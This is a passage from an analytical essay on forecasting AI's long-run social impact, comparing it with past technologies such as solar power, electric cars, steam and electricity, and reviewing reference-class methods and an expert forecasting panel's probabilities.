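Funk found that natural language processing was still a fairly small market in 2015. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later. Funk had measured an outcome that was still changing. Statisticians call such cases censored, and they are common in medicine. If a trial ends while a patient is alive, the researchers know only that the patient lived at least until then.

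Counting unfinished cases as failures makes failure look more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of every 100 promising technologies eventually transform society, and that half of those take more than thirty years. A count after thirty years would find only ten successes, so

true share = share visible so far ÷ fraction of successes visible by then = 10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%

Nobody knows this fraction for real technologies. If it were 0.8, the true share would be 12.5 percent, and if it were 0.25, 40 percent. A count can also be too high, because a technology that looks important may later fade, as nuclear power did when its share of electricity fell after 1996. But solar power, electric cars and neural networks looked like failures for decades before they recovered.

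### Solar power

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical solar cell in 1954. In 1979, President Carter set a goal of getting a fifth of American energy from the sun by 2000, though he counted wood and hydroelectric dams as solar. In 2000, solar panels supplied about 0.01% of the world's electricity, and a forecaster could reasonably have called them a disappointment.

The table shows what happened next. The output figures from 2015 onwards come from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), and the final share uses the world total in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026).

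| Year | Solar output (terawatt-hours) | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 1 | 0.01% |
| 2015 | 256 | About 1% |
| 2022 | 1,333 | About 5% |
| 2025 | 2,778 | 8.7% |

Solar output now doubles about every three years. It should pass nuclear output in 2026, according to Lempriere (2026) in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*.

Solar panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, an average fall of 12 percent a year. Prices fell even while solar supplied almost no electricity, because a few customers would pay a lot for it. Satellites had no good alternative power source, and later the Japanese and German governments subsidised rooftop panels. Each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 20 percent, which attracted more buyers. Superconducting wire never began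 a similar cycle of growing production and falling prices in the power industry.

Official projections missed much of this growth even after it had begun. Between 2002 and 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site. Even the agency's most optimistic scenarios since 1993 were far too low, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that installations would stay at about that level.

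The IEA replied that these scenarios only showed where existing policies would lead. That defence is reasonable for any one scenario but weak for the whole series, since governments kept adding support and prices kept falling. The agency's shorter-term forecasts also rose. In 2021 it forecast nearly 40 percent more growth in renewables for that year than it had a year earlier, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than it feared, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

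In its latest revision, in October 2025, the agency instead cut its forecast for renewables by 5 percent, mainly because of solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It still expected about 3,600 gigawatts of new solar capacity between 2025 and 2030. That is 600 to 720 gigawatts a year, depending on whether the period covers five years or six, and the world added 647 gigawatts in 2025. So the agency is again forecasting nearly flat annual additions. This time it could be right, because all growth slows eventually.

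It is hard to tell when growth will slow. The use of a new technology often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

use in year t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the final level, k sets the speed, and m is the year when use reaches half of L. In the early years the formula nearly equals L × e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth. If use doubles every three years, a curve with twice the final level and a midpoint three years later has nearly identical early values, so early figures are little help in estimating L.

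Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard ways of fitting the curve also tend to put its ceiling, L, too low, even with data on the first 30 percent of the curve. Using 120 past technologies as a guide, Wagenvoort forecast that solar would supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90 percent range of 13,000 to 470,000. The sample probably skews the forecast towards optimism, because it includes only technologies with records of a complete S-curve and so leaves out those that never took off.

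Solar now passes Funk's sales test easily. Even at ten cents a watt, the panels added in 2025 would have cost about $65 billion. Solar's effect on society, like nuclear power's, is smaller than its growth suggests, because electricity has the same uses whatever the source. The main gains so far are cleaner air, lower emissions and, in sunny places, cheaper power.

### Electric cars

About 38 percent of the roughly 4,200 cars that American manufacturers made in 1900 were electric, while 40 percent ran on steam and 22 percent on petrol. Electric cars started without a hand crank, and their short range mattered little when few good roads led out of town. But petrol cars became cheaper, and from 1912 some had electric starters too. By 1935 electric cars had almost disappeared. General Motors tried again in 1996 with the EV1, made about 1,100 of them, and later took most of them back and crushed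 them.

One in four new cars sold in 2025 was electric, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). In *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026), the agency expects the share to reach 29 percent in 2026. The electric car's recovery depended on lithium-ion batteries. Sony first sold them in 1991 for camcorders, and their price fell by roughly 90 percent after 2010. A forecaster in 1935 could hardly have known that makers of portable electronics would solve the electric car's main problem.

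The shift to electric cars is also unfinished. Cars last for years, so only about 5 percent of those on the road are electric. Even in Norway, where 97 percent of new cars in 2025 were electric, just over a third of all cars are. The IEA also counts plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine, as electric. Without them, electric cars were about 16 percent of world sales.

Electric car sales have risen steadily by 3.5 million a year since 2021. At that pace, it would take about 17 more years for all of the roughly 80 million cars sold each year to be electric. Sales also depend on government support. In the United States, they were 45 percent lower in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, after tax credits ended, although some buyers had rushed to buy before the deadline.

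### Neural networks

Today's language models are neural networks, programs that are built from many simple units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network, the perceptron. The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its own existence.

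In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do some simple tasks. One such task is to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit gives the inputs weights a and b, and switches on if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold c. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so c can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed c. But then a + b also exceeds c, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

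An extra layer of units solves the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train one, and Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless. Interest in neural networks collapsed. Funding for AI as a whole fell in the 1970s, including in Britain after a critical government report in 1973. It fell again in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in programs built from hand-written rules. Interest in neural networks revived briefly after 1986, when a method for training several layers became popular, but by the late 1990s most researchers preferred other techniques.

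Neural networks made a lasting recovery in 2012. In a contest to name the objects in photographs, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team. Its makers had over a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips designed for video games, neither of which Rosenblatt had when he built the perceptron. Neural networks would have belonged on a list of disappointing technologies thirty years after the perceptron, but after sixty years they were recognising speech and translating text on hundreds of millions of phones.

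A forecaster can't count the recovery of neural networks as a separate success in the reference class, because neural networks are the technology whose future is in question. The starting date for judging the technology is also open. AI has had nearly seventy years to bring about a revolution if we count from the perceptron, but only four if we count from ChatGPT.

### A late start and a slow effect

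Solar panels, electric cars and neural networks caught on late because for decades they were too expensive or too limited for most uses. A technology can also spread widely and still take decades to raise productivity, because people have to reorganise their work around it. The delay with steam was mainly of the first kind and with electricity mainly of the second, though writers often cite the two together.

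James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated how much steam engines, railways and steamships added to the growth of output per worker in Britain.

| Period | Added growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Compounded, steam's contributions come to about 1 percent by 1830 and 29 percent by 1910. Someone who assessed steam in 1830, about sixty years after Watt's patent, would have missed nearly all of its effect.

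Steam power's early impact was limited mainly by its cost. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and engineers needed decades to build safe high-pressure boilers. Steam power cost a Lancashire cotton mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910, according to Crafts (2003), an earlier version of *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Until 1830 British industry got as much power from water as from steam. The estimates of steam's impact omit gains from new methods it made possible elsewhere, but Crafts thought that most of those also came after 1850.

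Electricity spread before its benefits did. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, but David (1990) suggested that an observer in 1900 could already have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reported that American factory productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

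Steam-powered factories drove their machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which gained them little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one section without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

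David and Wright credited changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers another strong reason to reorganise.

Computers affected productivity sooner than steam had. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), a magazine article for the International Monetary Fund, suggests that AI could affect it as quickly as computers did, though it may not fulfill the most optimistic predictions. The evidence so far is ambiguous, since McKinsey's flat figure for firms reporting an effect on profit is consistent with either a slow effect or a small one.

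### When "still early" is an excuse

Supporters of any disappointing technology can say that it is still early, and no single year's results will prove them wrong. Sometimes they are right. *Timing Technology*, an essay arguing that forecasters often foresee an invention but misjudge its date, uses the videophone as an example. Visitors saw one at the 1964 New York World's Fair, commentators mocked the idea for decades, and now most smartphones can make video calls. But people choose examples like the videophone, solar power and electric cars because these technologies eventually succeeded, so they don't show how often such supporters are right.

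In the example of a hundred technologies, ninety look like failures after thirty years, and ten of those later recover. The count at thirty years therefore gives only half the true success rate, but a technology that looks like a failure then still has only an 11 percent chance of recovering. That chance should be even lower if costs have stopped falling, a physical limit stands in the way, or people already use something better. The table applies these tests to the three recoveries, at a time when each looked like a failure, and to two technologies whose supporters still hope they will succeed.

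| | Have costs stopped falling? | Is there a known limit? | Is a better rival in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power in 2000 | No | No | Yes, coal and gas |
| Electric cars in 1935 | Mostly | No | Yes, petrol cars |
| Neural networks in 1970 | No | Yes, for a single layer | Yes, hand-written programs |
| Supersonic passenger flight in 2026 | No airliner in service | Yes, drag | Yes, ordinary jets |
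| Fusion in 2026 | No power plant yet | No | Yes, several |

A better rival was in use in all five cases, so having one is weak evidence that a technology will stay modest, unless the rival is also keeping its lead. Solar was catching up quickly in 2000, but electric cars in 1935 were not, and they needed another seventy years. A technical limit matters only if it applies to every version of the technology. Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but researchers got around it by adding layers to their networks.

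An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag. At cruising speed Concorde produced about 7 times as much lift as drag, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747, so it needed more than twice the thrust to carry each tonne. Engineers can reduce this extra drag but not eliminate it. Noise is an easier problem. NASA is testing an aircraft whose shape should soften the sonic boom, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on supersonic flight over land. These efforts may bring back supersonic flights for people who can afford them, but they are unlikely to change how most people travel.

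There is a stronger case that fusion has been judged too early. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control it within two decades. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to customers, but nothing in physics rules one out. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules from the reaction. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the reaction released about 1 percent of the energy the system used. ITER, the large international project in France, plans to start using full fusion fuel in 2039.

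Fusion's rivals are improving in the meantime. According to Ember, the cost of batteries fell by 45 percent in 2025, which makes it cheaper to use solar power after dark. A fusion company would also have to pay for a large, complicated building, an expense that cheap fuel did not offset for ordinary nuclear power. Fusion might still suit countries with little sun or land. But unless its electricity became far cheaper than any available now, even a complete success would probably change daily life only about as much as France's reactors did.

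## Which technologies AI should be compared with

A forecast for AI based on past technologies depends on which ones the forecaster counts, because the share that changed society differs greatly between groups. Kahn and Wiener's list and Technology Review's picks covered inventions that looked promising. AI fits that group, but it is also a computing technology, perhaps a general-purpose technology, and perhaps the first thing since the arrival of humans that can do most of the work of a human mind.

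A probability estimate can change depending on which group of similar cases it is based on, which philosophers call the reference class problem. For example, a fifty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons has a lower chance of reaching eighty based on the death rate for smokers than on the rate for marathon runners, even if both rates are accurate. People usually see this as a difficulty for the view that a probability is a frequency. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argued that versions of the other main views have the same problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling a probability a personal estimate, because the estimate still depends on which facts about AI the forecaster starts from.

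Narrowing the class, for example to women of fifty who both smoke and run marathons, makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. A class that matched AI in every important respect would contain only AI. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods ease the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can test several ways of grouping them and keep whichever predicts deaths best. Someone forecasting AI's long-run impact can't run that test, because there is only one case and its outcome isn't known yet.

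| Class | Rule of membership | Members that changed society |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that looked transformative | Informed people publicly expected broad change | Some, probably a minority |
| General-purpose technologies | Most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt other inventions | All or nearly all |
| Computing technologies | They run on computer chips | The field as a whole, but few single products |
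| Events without close precedent | They began a new stage in the history of intelligence or economic growth | All, but there are only about three |

### Technologies that looked transformative

Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, compares AI with the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced most of human DNA by 2003. By his account, the smartest people in the world were sure that it would change human life forever, and some futurists thought it would let us end death. He calls the results notoriously underwhelming. His other example is nuclear power, which he thinks would have become the default source of energy if people had not obstructed it.

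Technologies belong to this class because people predicted they would bring a revolution, so AI clearly qualifies. The class is a good guide to how far we should trust enthusiasm, but a reactor and a DNA sequence have little else in common with a language model. It may also be too early to judge the genome project. DeBoer wrote in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that he didn't doubt that editing human genes would transform many parts of life in a hundred years. Gene editing would depend heavily on knowing the sequence.

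DeBoer asks enthusiasts to show him changes that have already happened. He points out that cars had remade the American landscape within 25 years of going on mass sale, and that anyone on a hill at night could see that a town had electricity. This test is a sensible way to judge what a technology has done so far, but a harsh way to predict what it will do. Steam power would still have failed it 60 years after Watt's patent, and ChatGPT will not have been out for 25 years until 2047.

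He also sketched a future in which AI disappoints, partly because large companies are slow to rely on it and revenue lags. Revenue has since grown very quickly. His doubts about companies have held up better, because McKinsey found no rise in the share of companies reporting an effect on profit from AI.

### General-purpose technologies

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, classes AI with steam, electricity and personal computers. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here stands for "general-purpose technology"), he argues that firms took decades to gain much from any of these because they first had to reorganise their work and invest in complementary equipment. He expects the same of AI. Millions of people already pay about $10 a month for language models, but Hanson's forecast is about effects large enough to show up in GDP growth or the share of people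 who work.

Andrew McAfee, whom Hanson quotes, expects faster effects because AI spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that companies need much more than that to get value from AI, and that many have struggled to do so. The gradual rise in the share of American firms using AI favours Hanson so far. But his argument is about timing, and it doesn't support the view that AI will end up like the MRI scanner. He thinks we will probably have transformative AI eventually, though a falling population might halt innovation first.

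Using the class of general-purpose technologies to predict the size of AI's impact assumes the answer, because a technology belongs to the class only if it has a large impact. Averaging the effects of past members is like forecasting a new novel's sales from the sales of past bestsellers. If a forecaster thinks AI has a 40 percent chance of proving to be general-purpose, the chance of a large impact by that route is also about 40 percent, so the class adds nothing to the estimate. The class is more useful for estimating how long a large impact would take, if one occurs.

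The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar compiled a well-known list of about two dozen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Most are included for what they had already done. Nanotechnology is included for what the economists expected from it in 2005, and few people would yet rank it with electricity. A fair comparison class for AI would contain only technologies that, like nanotechnology, experts called general-purpose before they could know, which is close to the class of technologies that looked transformative.

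### Computing technologies

Enthusiasts and sceptics both class AI with other computing technologies, but enthusiasts mention the internet and the smartphone, while sceptics mention the blockchain, virtual reality and the metaverse, a proposed network of virtual worlds. All of these run on chips, so any simple rule for choosing comparisons would include them all. Computing as a whole changed society, though most computing products did not, so the forecast depends on whether we treat AI as a product or as something closer to the whole field.

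The Centre for Future Generations gives three reasons to distinguish AI from virtual reality and blockchain: AI can do mental work, it can help build better AI, and it reaches people through networks and devices they already have. The third reason is weak because blockchain could also spread through existing networks and devices. AI's ability to help build better AI is a real difference, though frontier AI progress has not clearly accelerated yet. The ability to do mental work probably matters most, since firms spend a great deal on wages for it, whereas few firms had much need for a shared ledger.

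Hanson suggests a narrower class, booms in enthusiasm for automation. He counts four since 1900, each roughly in step with the American stock market. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end soon. Three completed cases are a small sample, and a crash does not mean that a technology's impact was modest. The internet kept spreading after 2000 and changed far more lives afterwards than before.

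### Events without close precedent

Some people think no earlier technology is a close match, because AI could do the thinking that produces technology. They compare AI with the arrival of humans, the start of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Aaronson and Barak had a similar comparison in mind for the two worlds in which AI becomes a kind of new species. A forecaster who uses these comparisons will expect enormous change.

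However, we remember the members of this class because they succeeded. Neanderthals also had large brains, tools and fire, but they lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years without changing the world much. Our own species spent most of its history without farming. The record is much less impressive if we count every large-brained human species, and not only the one that took over.

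*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue about when to use past cases, includes a dispute over comparisons as loose as those between AI and earlier technologies. One speaker objects that Kahneman generalised across things almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while the other speaker generalises across processes with different internal mechanisms. The other replies that this is just one more special reason for exempting a particular case. Both have a point. Anyone can find differences between a new case and the old ones, so a difference should count only if there is reason to think it affects the outcome.

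### Whether an exceptional period is improbable

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer argues that an unprecedented change is improbable. Cosmologists assume that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and deBoer thinks we should be just as reluctant to assume that we live at a special time. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years. If they last another 50,000, a life of 100 years covers 0.033 percent of the total (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33 percent). He thinks it is a very bad assumption that the most important period in history falls within such a small share of it.

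The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that this reasoning works only for events equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. New weapons and environmental disasters were much more likely in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age. As a check, Alexander considered when humanity came closest to destroying itself. He thinks it was probably in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

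A single striking case is weak evidence, but deBoer's own account of history also supports Alexander. DeBoer considers the changes of roughly 1870 to 1970, such as electricity, sanitation and antibiotics, far greater than anything since, even though that century made up only 0.033 percent of the 300,000 years of human history he uses.

DeBoer and Alexander then draw different conclusions from the same population figure. DeBoer noted that only about 7 percent of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, to show how little of history is concentrated in the present. Alexander used the figure to show that a special present isn't absurd. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all humans would have been alive to see it, which is about the share born in North America. He admitted that he couldn't use this to calculate the probability of such an event. If human history goes on for millions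 of years, the people alive today will be a tiny fraction of the total.

For inventions, Alexander preferred to measure history by economic growth. World output has tripled in deBoer's lifetime, from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. Alexander used logarithms, which treat each doubling as equally important, and estimated that 20 percent of all progress had happened in that time. A similar calculation for productivity gave 15 percent, which he took as his best guess for the chance that the greatest single advance so far fell within deBoer's life. History has had two changes on the scale that interested him, farming and industry, so he doubled this to get about a 30 percent chance of another such change in a lifetime.

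The 20 percent depends on when history starts. A tripling is 20 percent of all proportional growth if

ln 3 ÷ ln(total growth) = 1.10 ÷ 5.5 = 0.20

which means that output has grown about 240-fold in total, from $500 billion. The world economy was roughly that size in the sixteenth century, long after people began farming. Suppose we start before farming instead, with 5 million people who each produced about $600 worth of goods a year, or $3 billion together. Output has since grown 40,000-fold, and the share that falls in deBoer's lifetime is 1.10 ÷ 10.6, or about 10 percent. Doubling that gives 20 percent. This is still hundreds of times higher than deBoer's figure, but it rests on only two past events, and it covers a change from any cause, not just AI.

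DeBoer's reply focused on the slowdown in growth. An American from 1910 who visited 1960 would have found plumbing, electric light and refrigerators in most homes, and infant deaths down from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent. Someone from 1960 who visited 2010 would mostly have found better versions of the same things. DeBoer argued that if progress has already slowed, it may slow further. The slowdown is good evidence against extending an exponential curve into the future, but weaker evidence against a new technology speeding growth up again, since the Industrial Revolution began when growth was far slower than it is now.

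Both writers accept that evidence can override a prior, the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence. DeBoer wants extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim. Alexander notes that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 percent, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the window should disregard that figure. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from deBoer's 0.033 percent needs evidence about 3,000 times as likely in an exceptional period as in an ordinary one to reach even odds that the period is exceptional, while someone who starts from 30 percent needs evidence only 2.3 times as likely.

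Alexander's way of setting the prior seems better, because major inventions have clearly not arrived at a steady rate over the past 300,000 years. DeBoer is right about the psychology, though. If people in every age have felt that theirs was special, our feeling the same is almost no evidence that ours is. That applies to excitement about AI but not to measurements of what AI can do.

### Structured analogies

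A forecaster could draw on several cases from different classes, rather than choosing one class, and combine them using a fixed procedure. Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed such a procedure in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the new one, and match each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, which makes it harder for the experts to bias the result towards what they already believed.

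Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46 percent of forecasts were right, rising to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration did not help. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), also by Green and Armstrong, compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found that experts without a method did little better than the novices.

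The procedure helped, but more than half of the forecasts that used it were still wrong. The experts in the 60 percent group may also have already been better forecasters. Nobody alive experienced the spread of steam directly, and conflicts end much sooner than technological revolutions. Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups*, applied the method to the long-term future of an economy, but they were not trying to evaluate its accuracy.

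A structured procedure also can't correct for a biased reference class. Green and Armstrong later used structured analogies to study what they called the "global warming alarm movement". Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". Green and Armstrong had sensibly asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest cases. But people seldom call a warning an alarm once it has come true, so a search for past alarms will tend to find false ones. A search for hyped technologies will likewise tend to miss those that succeeded, such as electricity.

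### Weighting cases by similarity

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested ways of combining cases. In a study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew. A second study forecast what films would earn. According to McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, the only information about each film was a poster and a line or two of description, and the researchers collected ratings of its similarity to 40 other films. Forecasts that gave more weight to similar films were more accurate than standard regression models.

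In its simplest form, a similarity-weighted forecast is

forecast = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here x is the outcome of each past case and s is its similarity to the new one. For AI, let x be 1 if a technology changed society broadly and 0 if it did not, so that the forecast is the chance that AI will change society broadly. The table scores five technologies on five features that AI arguably has, and s is the number of these features each technology has. The scores are rough judgments for illustration.

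| | Uses in most industries | Fast-falling price | Works with existing networks or equipment | Widespread public worry | Sells without public subsidy | Similarity | Changed society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Nuclear power | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | No |
| GM crops | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | No |
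| MRI scanners | No | No | No | No | Yes | 1 | No |

The two technologies that changed society have a combined similarity of 7, out of 13 for all five, so

forecast = 7 ÷ 13 ≈ 54%

Without the weights, the forecast would be two out of five, or 40 percent. The weights raise it by 14 points, but other defensible choices change it by more.

| Change to the example | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
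| Replace MRI scanners with smartphones (similarity 4, changed society) | 69% |
| Replace the internet with the blockchain (similarity 2, did not) | 27% |
| Keep the internet but count its impact as modest, as Krugman might | 23% |

The feature "uses in most industries" also partly describes success, just as being classed as a general-purpose technology does. It would be fairer to score each technology as it was at AI's present age. In 1886, four years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, people used electricity mostly for lighting. Removing electricity's point for uses in most industries lowers the forecast to 50 percent. The change is small here, but scoring every past success with hindsight would make them all look more like AI than they did at the time.

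More cases would make the forecast steadier. If every case has equal weight, swapping one can move the forecast by 20 percentage points in a list of five, but by only 2.5 in a list of forty. Lovallo and his colleagues could find forty comparable films because studios release hundreds every year. It would be hard to find forty inventions that many informed people expected to change society, that have had time to do so, and that share more than one or two important features with AI.

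## How much probability forecasters give to a modest outcome for AI

Past cases give an unstable forecast for AI because so few of them resemble it. Another approach is to ask informed people for a probability and let them use whatever evidence they find convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, does this by regularly surveying a panel about AI. Some economists have instead estimated AI's effect from the tasks it can do, without comparing it to any earlier technology. A few people have bet on the outcome.

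### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first results. Of the panel's 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The surveys also go to 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

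People who agree to answer regular surveys about AI may think it more important than people who decline. Of the experts who took part, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about powerful AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 8 percent of participants, compared with 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct for invited experts who declined because they thought the subject was overblown.

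In mid-2025 the panelists gave probabilities for AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040, using levels 5 to 10 of Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026. The table shows the average answers, and the first column is calculated by subtraction.

| | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
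| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |

Silver puts electricity, cars and the internet at level 8, so the experts gave about a 30 percent chance to an outcome that is modest in the absolute sense. The chance that AI ends up like MRI scanners or GM crops must be lower, because level 7 also includes social media, which billions of people use. In 2025 the experts gave 16 percent to levels 5 and 6 together and 21 percent to level 7. If they split the 30 percent in the same proportions in 2026, the chance of level 6 or below would be

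30% × 16 ÷ 37 ≈ 13%

MRI scanners fit level 6, since they disrupted their field and had some effects beyond it. Someone who puts GM crops at a low 7 would use a figure somewhat above 13 percent.

The forecasts rose between the two rounds even among people who answered both times. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On Silver's tenfold scale, the later averages imply about 1.6 and 2.5 times as much impact. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals (74 percent) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent rose and 11 percent fell by more than one level.

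Murphy and colleagues said they would never score these probabilities for accuracy because the question's scale is subjective. Panelists can win prizes for accuracy on other questions, but the only prizes for this one were for thoughtful explanations.

In 2025 the panel's experts also estimated what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose "slow progress" as the scenario that best matched AI's progress. Their average answer was 28 percent. This is not the probability of a modest outcome, because an expert could be sure that progress will not be slow and still expect 28 percent of colleagues to say that it was. The scenario also described AI's abilities, not its effects, and even under slow progress AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

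### Why some panelists expected little

Many of the panelists who gave low forecasts in 2025 thought AI was at level 5 or 6 at the time. One considered it an extension of the internet, like a "super-Google search". Most of the panelists who gave high forecasts thought AI had already passed level 6, and many thought it had reached level 7. Part of this disagreement is about how much of AI's effect to credit to the internet, which supplied its training text and its users. A panelist who credits the internet with most of that effect could give AI a low level in 2040 and still expect daily life to change a great deal.

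Other forecasters with low expectations for AI thought shortages of energy, chips and production capacity would slow it down. One doubted that ordinary people would find much to buy, and asked how AI would deliver better, cheaper healthcare. Several cited history, and one of them estimated that integrated circuits took about 15 years to change electronics and that computers took about 25 years to have their effect. Both technologies succeeded slowly, so these precedents matter less for forecasts about 2053, Lalartu's date, than for forecasts about 2040.

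A further question from 2026 looks beyond 2040. It asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, even odds that it would happen by 2050. Together these imply

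80% × 50% = 40%

for AGI by 2050, although the two medians may come from different people. It would be hard to call such a system modest once it was in wide use. But the definition lets it cost up to five times as much as a human worker, and at that price many firms would keep their staff. Even so, a modest outcome should be less likely in 2053 than in 2040, because AI would have had 13 more years to improve and spread.

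The panel has also underestimated AI's recent progress. In 2025 the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would solve 75 percent of the main problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Only 23 percent of experts expected it to reach 90 percent by then. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

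Something similar happened with METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. When the 2026 survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert also predicted that the record would not reach 8 hours until 2030. If it kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute found, it would pass 8 hours before the end of 2026.

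These misses don't show that the panel's forecasts of AI's impact are also too low, because a panel could underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate how much people will use it. In the LessWrong post *zeshen's shortform*, zeshen expected AI to beat even the most optimistic predictions on tests while the tests became less and less connected to reality. The steady share of companies reporting an effect on profit fits that view.

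### Estimates from economic models

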